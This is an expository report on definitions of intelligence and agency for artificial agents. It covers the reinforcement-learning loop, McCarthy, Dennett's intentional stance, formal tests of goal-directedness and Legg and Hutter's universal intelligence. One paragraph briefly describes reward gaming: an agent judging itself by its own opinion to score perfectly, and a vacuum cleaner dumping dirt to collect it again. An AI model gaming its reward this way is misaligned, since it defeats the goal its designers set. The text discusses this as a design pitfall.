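# Defining intelligence for artificial agents: goals, environments and internal models

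## Agents, environments and the systems used as test cases

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations from an environment and produces actions that affect it. Chess programs, robot vacuum cleaners and language models that operate computers are all agents. A definition of intelligence for agents should let us determine which of them are intelligent, or how intelligent each one is. Psychologists' tests for people transfer badly to machines. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, point out that the memory and arithmetic tasks in some intelligence tests are trivial for a machine. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the example of repeating back a string of digits. A child's ability to do this correlates well with the child's other abilities, but even a very limited computer can do it.

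Researchers have looked for definitions of intelligence that don't refer to humans or any particular hardware. They disagree about whether such a definition should consider only what an agent does or also the processes behind its behavior. A related dispute is whether an intelligent agent must contain a model of its environment, meaning information from which one could predict how the environment will behave.

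### The agent-environment loop

Most formal definitions of intelligence start from a model used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation, the agent responds with an action, and the environment, which the action may have changed, sends the next observation. The history is the record of all observations and actions so far. The agent's policy is the rule that maps the history to the next action or, if the choice is partly random, to a probability for each possible action. The environment is likewise a rule that maps the history to a probability for each possible next observation.

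The agent also needs a goal. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without one might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would have no observable consequences. A designer could build the goal in, but this would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would require an agent that understands language, which excludes dogs and cats. Legg and Hutter instead have the environment send a reward with each observation, a number that indicates how good the agent's present situation is. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns reward differs from one environment to the next.

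Legg and Hutter illustrate their notation with four observations and a reward for each: cold (0), warm (1), hot (0.3) and roasting (0). Suppose these describe a room where the agent can switch a heater on or off. The room is cold, and the agent switches the heater on. The room becomes warm, and the agent leaves the heater on. The room becomes hot, the agent switches the heater off, and the room becomes warm again. The history is cold, on, warm, on, hot, off, warm, and the rewards add up to 2.3. Switching the heater off one step earlier might have earned more, or the room might have gone cold again, depending on the environment, which the agent need not know in advance. The agent's policy has to supply an action for every history that could arise.

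Adding up rewards conceals a decision about time, and Legg and Hutter show this with an even simpler environment. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward is whichever number the agent last chose, so choosing 1 every time is best. One agent chooses at random. Another chooses 0 for the first 100 turns, then 1 until turn 5,000, and at random from then on. The random agent is ahead for the first hundred turns. The other draws level at about turn 200 and has nearly twice as much reward by turn 5,000, after which both earn at the same rate. Nothing said so far determines which is the better agent. Reinforcement learning usually settles the matter with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and defines the value of a policy π in an environment μ as

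$$V(\pi,\mu) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here r_1 is the reward in the first turn, r_2 the reward in the second, and so on, and **E** is the average over all the histories that may result. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so if the rewards are between 0 and 1, the value is too. The random agent scores about 0.5 at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.999, while its rival's score rises from almost nothing to about 0.9. Each agent behaves the same way in both calculations, so the rival's score changes only because time is weighted differently.

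The source of the reward also matters. Russell and Norvig, in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, insist that a performance measure should evaluate states of the environment, never the agent's opinion of its own performance, because an agent could otherwise achieve a perfect score by deluding itself. Even a measure based on the environment can be badly chosen. If a designer scores a vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up, its best policy is to clean, dump the dirt on the floor and clean again. Legg and Hutter concede that reward is strictly an interpretation of the environment's state, and that in humans this interpretation happens inside the agent, as with pain. They still place it in the environment for convenience, but note that a separate goal system would be more accurate. The loop also separates agent and environment more cleanly than is possible for a physical machine,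 which is embedded in its environment and runs on hardware that the environment can alter.

The same loop describes current systems that use language models. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, formalizes it with histories, policies and discounted rewards, much as above. In the survey, actions are mostly text, and the policy corresponds to the model's internal parameters.

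### What textbooks count as an agent

Textbook definitions of an agent are very broad. Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in the textbook section *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, require only that an agent act in an environment, and they list worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, robots, humans, companies and countries as examples. Wind and rain eroding a landscape also qualify, though arguably not as computational agents. The lecture slides for their textbook add bacteria and Real Madrid. They also list a book and a sentence, with question marks, since a book might be said to convince or inspire.

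Exact definitions of an agent are almost as broad as informal ones. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as any function from histories to probabilities of actions, provided there are at least two possible actions and two possible observations. An environment is the same kind of function but gives probabilities of observations, so swapping the names of actions and observations turns it into an agent. A room can therefore be called an agent whose actions are temperatures, with the thermostat as its environment.

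Russell and Norvig regard the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. They write that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 on perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this description would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

Wooldridge reports in *Intelligent Agents* that the field has no universally accepted definition of an agent and agrees on little beyond the importance of autonomy, which he describes as the ability to act without intervention from humans or other systems. His own definition includes thermostats and a small program that changes a screen icon when mail arrives, though he notes that we don't usually think of either as an agent, let alone an intelligent one.

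Because "agent" is such a broad term, "intelligent" needs its own definition. Wooldridge calls an agent intelligent only if it responds in good time to changes around it, takes the initiative in pursuing its goals and can deal with other agents. He finds it easy to build a system that only reacts or one that only follows a procedure towards a goal, but hard to build one that balances the two. Poole and Mackworth treat intelligence as a matter of degree. They judge an agent by whether its actions suit its circumstances, goals and limits, whether it considers both short-term and long-term consequences, whether it learns from experience, and whether it copes with changes in its environment or goals.

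### McCarthy's formula and three choices

The most common starting point is a sentence by John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field: "Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." The word "computational" excludes physical ability. If two robots run the same program, the one with the stronger arm can achieve more goals, but nobody would call it more intelligent. McCarthy did not think he had a solid definition independent of human intelligence, because researchers could not yet characterise in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent.

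The formula also leaves open what a goal is. According to Matuschak's notes on an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton, Sutton started from McCarthy's sentence in 2016 and immediately asked whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal. He took his answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Legg and Hutter focused instead on the ability to achieve goals. Their measure, universal intelligence, adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments.

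Turning McCarthy's sentence into a definition requires three choices, and most disagreements in the literature come from them. Tests of likeness to humans, such as the imitation game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, measure something different because, as McCarthy notes, a machine could be intelligent without knowing enough about people to imitate one.

#### Behaviour or mechanism

Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function, the policy seen from outside, from the agent program that implements it on a physical machine. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is on and whether there is dirt there, and its whole program is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. A programmer could implement the same function with an entirely different program that looks up each action in a huge table with an entry for every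 sequence of observations.

Poole and Mackworth judge an agent solely by its function, meaning how it acts. They hold that acting intelligently is being intelligent, so intelligence cannot be faked. McCarthy looks at the program and holds that intelligence involves mechanisms, only some of which researchers understand. In his view, the chess programs of his day reached grandmaster level with few of the mechanisms a human player uses, substituting large amounts of computation for understanding.

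Some recent definitions make the score depend on the system's mechanism. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) takes the logarithm of the number of outputs a system can produce and divides it by the size of its mechanism in bits. A table of all products of single digits takes about 700 bits. Adding about 100 bits of rules for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits gives the multiplication method taught in schools, which works for numbers of any length. As the numbers grow longer, the method's score rises without limit. The score of a table that stores every product falls towards zero, even though both give the same answers wherever the table has an entry.

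*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) gives two arguments against relying on behaviour. The first is that circumstances can hide an ability, as when the best poker player loses through bad luck. This is a problem for judging by a single game, but not for judging by policies, because a policy covers every history that could arise, including bad hands. The second argument, that systems with the same outward behaviour can differ greatly inside, is more fundamental. It does not settle the matter, since the two sides disagree about whether such a difference bears on intelligence. A purely behavioural definition does, however, leave unexplained how intelligence produces intelligent behaviour. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that definitions rarely describe this, and asks how the general factor behind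 IQ scores would help anyone survive on a desert island.

#### A threshold or a scale

McCarthy does not treat machine intelligence as a yes-or-no question. He would call a program "somewhat intelligent" if it performs impressively on tasks that need only well-understood mechanisms. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) instead sets a minimum requirement for agency that excludes thermostats, on the ground that they compare the temperature with a set point but do not appraise what matters. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) likewise reserves the word "agent" for systems that meet three conditions connected with utility, and calls thermostats and cells agents only in a "broad and metaphorical sense".

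These thresholds are for agency, while McCarthy was talking about intelligence, so the positions are compatible. One could set a minimum requirement for being an agent and measure degrees of intelligence above it. A low score on an intelligence scale does not prove that a system is not an agent.

#### Present skill or the ability to gain it

Most of the psychologists' definitions that Legg and Hutter collected are about learning. W. F. Dearborn defines intelligence as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and S. S. Colvin calls a person intelligent who "has learned, or can learn" to adjust to the environment. Legg and Hutter accept that if the ability to learn is what makes an agent intelligent, the agent need not be the best in any particular environment, especially before it has had time to learn.

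Russell and Norvig note that an agent whose designer knew the environment completely can act correctly without learning, but such agents are fragile. The female sphex wasp, for example, drags a caterpillar to her burrow, then goes in to inspect it before pulling the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and she will repeat this dozens of times.

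*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a capacity to "acquire, compress, and deploy useful internal structure" under limited resources. The structure may be evolved as well as learned, which makes the wasp a hard case because it only deploys structure acquired through evolution.

### Five test systems

Definitions are easier to compare when we apply them all to the same few systems. This report uses five, all of them in or around the heated room.

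The doorstop is a wooden wedge that holds the room's door open. It does the same thing whatever happens, so describing it as a policy requires inventing a second action that it never takes.

A thermostat compares the measured temperature with a set point. Wooldridge gives two rules for it, which turn the heating on if it is too cold and off if the temperature is OK. The thermostat is the standard example of a reactive system, which applies fixed rules to its current inputs and stores no prediction of its environment.

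The lookup table stores an action for every possible history of observations and does no computation beyond looking it up. Russell and Norvig's version adds each new observation to a list and looks up the whole list. With four possible observations and one reading a minute, a table covering an hour in the room needs almost 2 × 10^36 entries. Russell and Norvig note that a table for chess would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. If its designer fills the table with the thermostat's choices, it has the same policy as the thermostat.

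The planner chooses among possible actions by predicting and comparing their results. Like the planning programs McCarthy describes, it works out a sequence of actions from general facts about the world (here, how fast the room warms and cools), facts about the present situation and a statement of the goal. If someone insulates the room, correcting the stored facts changes every plan that depends on them.

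The learner may begin with a poor policy and improve it. In Russell and Norvig's scheme, one part chooses actions, and a second part changes the first based on feedback about how well the learner is doing against a fixed standard. Another part proposes experiments, such as leaving the heater off for an hour to find out how quickly the room cools.

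## When a system has a goal: the thermostat and the intentional stance

McCarthy's formula measures intelligence by success at achieving goals, so we can't apply it to a system without knowing whether the system has goals and what they are. Much of the debate about this uses the thermostat as an example. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature, but many people would hesitate to say that it wants to.

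### McCarthy and Searle on the beliefs of thermostats

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, provided one does so conservatively. Sometimes it is necessary, because there is no other way to express what one knows about the machine's state. According to Agent Communications Vault's page of the same name, McCarthy considered an ascription legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict, repair or improve the machine.

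McCarthy applied this even to thermostats, though he accepted that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing thoughts to it. He defended including such simple cases by comparing them to zero and one. Nobody needs numbers to count nothing or a single thing, but mathematicians have found that the number system works best when it includes both.

The philosopher John Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three: that it's too hot in here, that it's too cold in here, and that it's just right in here. In a passage from *Minds, Brains, and Science*, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle calls this his favourite example of exaggerated claims on behalf of the computer.

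Searle's general argument against such claims is the Chinese room. In this thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols and produces convincing answers in Chinese without understanding them. Searle concludes that producing the right outputs is not enough for understanding. If he is right, switching the heater at the right moments isn't enough for a thermostat to have beliefs.

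Searle and McCarthy were partly arguing about different things. Searle asks what goes on inside the system, while McCarthy asks what an observer can learn from a description of it. McCarthy's descriptions can be useful even if the Chinese room argument is right, but their usefulness doesn't show that thermostats have anything like human beliefs. McCarthy's weaker claim may be enough for a definition of intelligence as success at goals, since applying that definition only requires knowing which outcomes count as success.

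### Dennett's intentional stance and Sutton's definition

Dennett developed this weaker claim into a general account. He describes three ways to predict a system's behaviour: from its physical constitution and the laws of physics (the physical stance), from how it is designed to operate (the design stance), or by ascribing beliefs and desires to it (the intentional stance). On his view, we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour.

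*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but this doesn't explain its parabolic path, which Newton's laws predict directly. At the other extreme is a program that plays games. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves can play Go well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts much of its behavior.

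Dennett calls the thermostat the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" describe it about equally simply.

Sutton's 2016 note, as Matuschak summarises it, uses this idea to define a goal-seeking system as one that people understand more usefully by its outcomes than by its mechanisms. A resident does best to think of the thermostat as trying to maintain a temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. Whether a system has a goal therefore depends on both the system and its observer. Sutton also made this argument in a 2020 journal paper, which mkschleg summarises in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*.

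If we combine this with McCarthy's formula, whether a thermostat has any intelligence seems to depend on who we ask, the resident or the technician. Several researchers have tried to replace "useful" with something we can calculate.

### Agents and devices: comparing two explanations

Orseau and colleagues imagine an observer who records a system's inputs and outputs. A device explanation is a rule that gives the probability of each output from the inputs and outputs so far. In an agent explanation, the system has a utility function u, which scores outcomes, and it chooses a best action for u with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know how error-prone the agent is, so the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

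There are many possible rules and many possible goals. The observer gives each a weight and averages the probabilities they assign to the recorded outputs:

$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),\qquad M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x)$$

Here d is a device rule and π_u is the policy of an agent with utility function u. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

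$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

The answer depends on the weights. Orseau and colleagues consider giving every computable rule a weight that halves with each extra bit in its description. But a device rule can then contain a complete planning program, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of that program. They suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute. Because the planning in the agent explanation isn't penalised, everything may then start to look like an agent, so they propose giving goals lower weights too.

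Their experiments used a much smaller setting. A triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device rule chooses each move based on the last move and the kind of cell in front, which allows about 10^14 deterministic rules. An agent's goal is to reach a particular one of the four balloons. The experimenters moved the triangle along various paths and calculated how well each explanation fitted. The numbers below are negative natural logarithms of the probability that each explanation assigns to the path, so a lower number means a better fit, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

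| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the balloon was hard to reach, and a goal still explained the path far better than a rule did. The path that changes direction counted as an agent's only because the agent explanation allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without this allowance, its score was 92.14, which favored the device explanation. A triangle that followed walls also counted as a device, because the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains its path without a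 goal.

For the random path, the formula gave a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device, although neither explanation fitted well. The formula is limited because it can only divide the probability between the two explanations it has.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two further problems. If a system makes only a single choice between two options, its behaviour is already too short for a goal to compress. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake an accident for a purpose. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but nobody would call it an agent.

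### Discovering agents: what would happen if actions had other effects

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices.

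Their example is a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse reaches the intended side only a quarter of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will choose left.

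The formal version uses a causal model, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. Here the choice affects the position, and the position affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Each variable also has a mechanism, a second variable that determines how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule, and the mechanism of the position is the slipperiness of the ice. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the mouse learn about the change, and records whether its decision rule changes.

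More experiments show what the mouse's goal is. If the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it also stops adapting to where the cheese is, so it was adapting for the sake of the consequences. An algorithm uses such results to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm is correct under several assumptions, including that every agent chooses optimally in every situation the experimenter creates. Real animals and machines often don't, so the proof is less informative about them.

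In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticise the dependence on mechanism variables. The definition doesn't specify which variables are mechanisms, and one can draw essentially the same causal model with or without them. The algorithm finds an agent in one version of the mouse model but not in the other.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a quantity, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. A policy is goal-directed towards a utility function U to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues U. The difficulty is deciding what this assumption predicts, because a system may pursue a goal badly. For each level of expected utility that is attainable, they therefore take the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a set of reference policies,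 Π_U, which range from the worst possible at pursuing U to the best. The measure compares the best prediction from this set with a prediction by pure chance:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\mathbf{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\log \pi'(D\mid I_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

The sum is over the decisions D, I_D is the information available at each decision and |D| is the number of options.

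In their example, a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it with probability 0.8, as does the best reference policy. The log probability this policy gives to the mouse's choice averages −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A policy scores 0 if it chooses uniformly at random or if it can't affect the outcome in question. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score.

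If the observer doesn't know the goal, the measure takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure with known and unknown goals in a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal square while wind blows it towards a cliff. For optimal policies, goal-directedness towards the known goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8 as they enlarged the goal region from one square to three, then rose slightly to 18.9 at four. They attribute the fall to success being weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for the goal when many policies would succeed. With the goal unknown, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards those squares.

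A policy's goal-directedness score depends heavily on which outcomes are considered. Any deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it produces.

### A thermostat with swapped wires

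Applying all these definitions to one case makes their differences clear. Suppose the thermostat in the heated room has a set point of 20 degrees. It sends "on" when the room is colder than this and "off" otherwise. An electrician then swaps the wires, so that "on" stops the heater and "off" starts it. At 19 degrees the thermostat sends "on", which stops the heater. The thermostat keeps sending "on" as the room cools to the temperature of the air outside. If the room had been at 21 degrees, the heater would have run continuously.

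The learner starts with the same rule in the same room. After two readings, it has recorded that the room gets colder when it sends "on", so it reverses its signals and brings the room back to 20 degrees.

A resident who takes the intentional stance towards the thermostat, and expects it to keep the room at 20 degrees, will now be wrong. She could stop attributing a goal to it and predict from its rule, or she could keep the goal and also attribute to it the false belief that "on" warms the room. Both approaches predict the thermostat's signals equally well, so predictive usefulness doesn't decide between them. With the learner, she can predict the final temperature from the goal alone. She can also use the goal to predict that the engineer who designed the thermostat will change the wiring or the rule after hearing about the problem.

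To apply Orseau and colleagues' formula, suppose an observer takes 100 readings and considers only the goal of bringing the room to 20 degrees, along with device rules that respond to whether the room is too cold. Before the swap, half the readings are cold and the thermostat always sends the right signal. Under the agent explanation, the probability of these signals is 1/101, the average of (1 − ε)^100 over all values of ε. Under the device explanation, the observer has to learn separately what the thermostat does in the cold and in the warmth, so the probability is 1/51 for each and 1/2,601 for both. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is then 0.96. It is this high because the observer was given the right goal in advance. With 26 equally likely goals, of which only this one fits, it would be about one half, which agrees with Dennett's view of the thermostat as a borderline case.

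After the swap, every signal is wrong. An agent with ε = 1 always chooses wrongly, so the agent explanation still gets 1/101. The room stays cold, so the device explanation covers only one situation and also gets 1/101. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore exactly one half. This is an odd result for a system that fails at its supposed goal every time, and it depends on allowing agents that are wrong more often than right. If we limit ε to at most one half, the probability falls below 10^−30.

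If half of all readings are cold, and the learner sends 98 right signals and two wrong ones in the cold, its calculated probability of being an agent is 0.86. For the engineer, who makes a single decision about how to connect the wires, the probability is one half whatever she decides. This illustrates Kenton and colleagues' objection about single choices. To judge whether she is an agent, one would need to watch her design many thermostats.

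MacDermott and colleagues point out a similar oddity in their own measure. A policy that does as badly as possible at a goal can score as high as one that does as well as possible, because neither is likely to happen by accident. If we score each signal by whether it moves the room towards 20 degrees, the thermostat gets 0.69 per signal both before and after the swap. They mention that the score could be made negative for policies that do worse than chance, which would change the thermostat's score after the swap to −0.69. The learner's two mistakes reduce its average to about 0.60. Suppose the engineer works equally often with normal heaters and ones with reversed wires. She scores 0.69 per job if she always matches the thermostat to the heater, but 0 if she connects every heater the same way out of habit.

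Kenton and colleagues discuss almost the same case, in which someone has changed the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent, while the learner does adapt and is one. The engineer is an agent too, because she would have designed the thermostat differently if she had known about the heater. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore counts as an agent. Similarly, they say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

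This verdict best fits the difference between the thermostat and the learner, but it relies on a narrow meaning of "policy". Kenton and colleagues mean the rule a system uses in one round, which earlier rounds may have changed. If a policy instead maps whole histories to actions, as in the agent-environment loop, the learner's policy stays the same, because it always included reversing the signals after a history in which "on" made the room colder.

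### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. They start from a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, on which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that deciding whether a system meets each of these four conditions requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

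They assume that most systems have several plausible boundaries. When a person uses a stick, we could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. When a program learns with a neural network, we could include the whole network or only its last few layers, and this choice may affect which policy is optimal. Similarly, we could consider the thermostat with or without its engineer.

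To illustrate the source of action, they compare a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The wall's fall doesn't seem to originate in the wall. However, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, the causal method for finding the source of an action depends on which variables the modeller includes. The method may therefore identify an agent under one plausible choice of variables but not under another.

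Any system with outputs can be described as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Similarly, research on inferring rewards from behaviour has shown that a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. To exclude such trivial goals, we need an additional principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

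Adaptation is relative because someone has to decide which changes count. A thermostat seems to adapt if we look at its output, which changes with the temperature, but not if we look at its rule, which always gives the same output for the same input. Since all four conditions depend on such choices, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency does too. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to future work.

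The premises seem right, but Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which doesn't follow from there being more than one option. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but once we choose, there is a correct answer. Likewise, there is a correct answer about whether a system adapts to the swapped wires once we choose what the system includes. The thermostat alone doesn't adapt, but the thermostat and engineer together do.

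Some frames are also better than others. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one could develop Dennett's stance into a principle for choosing frames by their power to predict or explain. Treating a rock as if it wants to convince us that it is a rock lets us predict nothing that physics doesn't. If we treat the thermostat as having the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, we can predict its effect on the room only while it is wired correctly, but treating the learner the same way lets us predict its effect after the swap too. An observer who wants predictions that hold when conditions change therefore has a reason to treat the two systems differently.

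Predictive success can't settle every case. The resident and the technician want to predict different things, and Orseau and colleagues' probabilities depend on the observer's background knowledge and choice of weights. An observer with unlimited computing power might predict everything from physics and never need to attribute a goal to the system. Predictive success still limits the disagreement, because observers who agree on what to predict, under which conditions and with what resources, can test their descriptions against the same behaviour.

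### Having a goal and being intelligent

None of these definitions measures intelligence. Orseau and colleagues' triangle was clearly an agent, although it took almost twice as many steps as it needed. In MacDermott and colleagues' grid, optimal policies scored lower when the goal was easier to reach, so the score can fall without a loss of ability. The thermostat with swapped wires keeps its full score even though it fails completely. Kenton and colleagues' test comes closer to something we might call intelligence, because it requires a system to respond when the effects of its actions change, but the mouse on the ice passes with one correct choice between left and right.

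Abel and colleagues consider the relationship between intelligence and agency an open question, including whether either requires the other. Under McCarthy's formula, a system can succeed only relative to a goal. If we accept that the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, it succeeds almost perfectly in a room with the right wiring, and a brilliant planner could hardly do better. The thermostat's limits appear only when we change the room, the wiring or the goal.

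## Intelligence as success across many environments

Testing a thermostat in only one room would not reveal its limits. Legg and Hutter (2007) avoid this problem in *Universal Intelligence* by scoring an agent on its success in every environment a computer could simulate.

### What the informal definitions share

Legg and Hutter started from about 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*). Nearly all describe intelligence as a property of something that interacts with an external environment, problem or situation. They also connect intelligence with success, which implies that the agent has a goal. Many emphasise learning and adaptation, from which Legg and Hutter infer that an intelligent agent must cope with a range of environments that it doesn't fully know in advance. They combine these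 features in one sentence, which describes intelligence as a measure of how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter define intelligence without mentioning any particular mental ability. The psychologist Lewis Terman had defined it as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, but Legg and Hutter object that this only replaces the problem of defining intelligence with that of defining abstract thinking. Another psychologist, V. A. C. Henmon, included the possession of knowledge, which raises the question of whether a library is intelligent. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities an agent has. If success in many environments requires abstract thinking or knowledge, an agent without them will do badly.

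### The formula

To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter give an agent with policy π the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V(\pi,\mu)$$

Υ(π) (upsilon of π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. E is the set of all environments included in the total, and μ is one of them. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ in bits, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. We multiply the weight by the expected reward for each environment, and Σ means that we add up the results.

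V is the expected sum of all rewards, without the discounting that is usual in reinforcement learning. Discounting requires someone to choose a factor γ, which limits how far ahead an agent benefits from planning. With γ = 0.95, the limit is about 20 turns. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and for any limit, some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition, not a different one for each γ, so they left out discounting and admitted only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Without this bound, the sum could be infinite, and one environment with large rewards could outweigh all the others.

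E contains every such environment that is computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of each next observation and reward. Computable environments can still be random. For example, a very short program can state that a fair coin lands heads with probability one half, even though no program can predict the tosses. Legg and Hutter exclude incomputable environments because no computer could run a test in them, and because most have so little structure that an agent could learn nothing. They knew of no evidence that the physical universe is incomputable in this sense.

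There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests often rely on this principle. If a test asks how the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but then gives 58. We reject 58 because the formula is needlessly complicated. If simple environments have more weight, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do better on average.

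A more intelligent agent won't do better every time. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note only if the answer is yes. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes. But in the thirteenth round, the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

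The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how difficult it is, and a complex environment can be easy. For example, an environment could follow intricate rules but give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the reference machine

Legg and Hutter measure complexity by the length of a program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x is

$$K(x)=\min_p\{\,\ell(p): U(p)=x\,\}$$

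Here p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and U is the reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. For most long strings of random bits, no program that prints the string is much shorter than the string itself.

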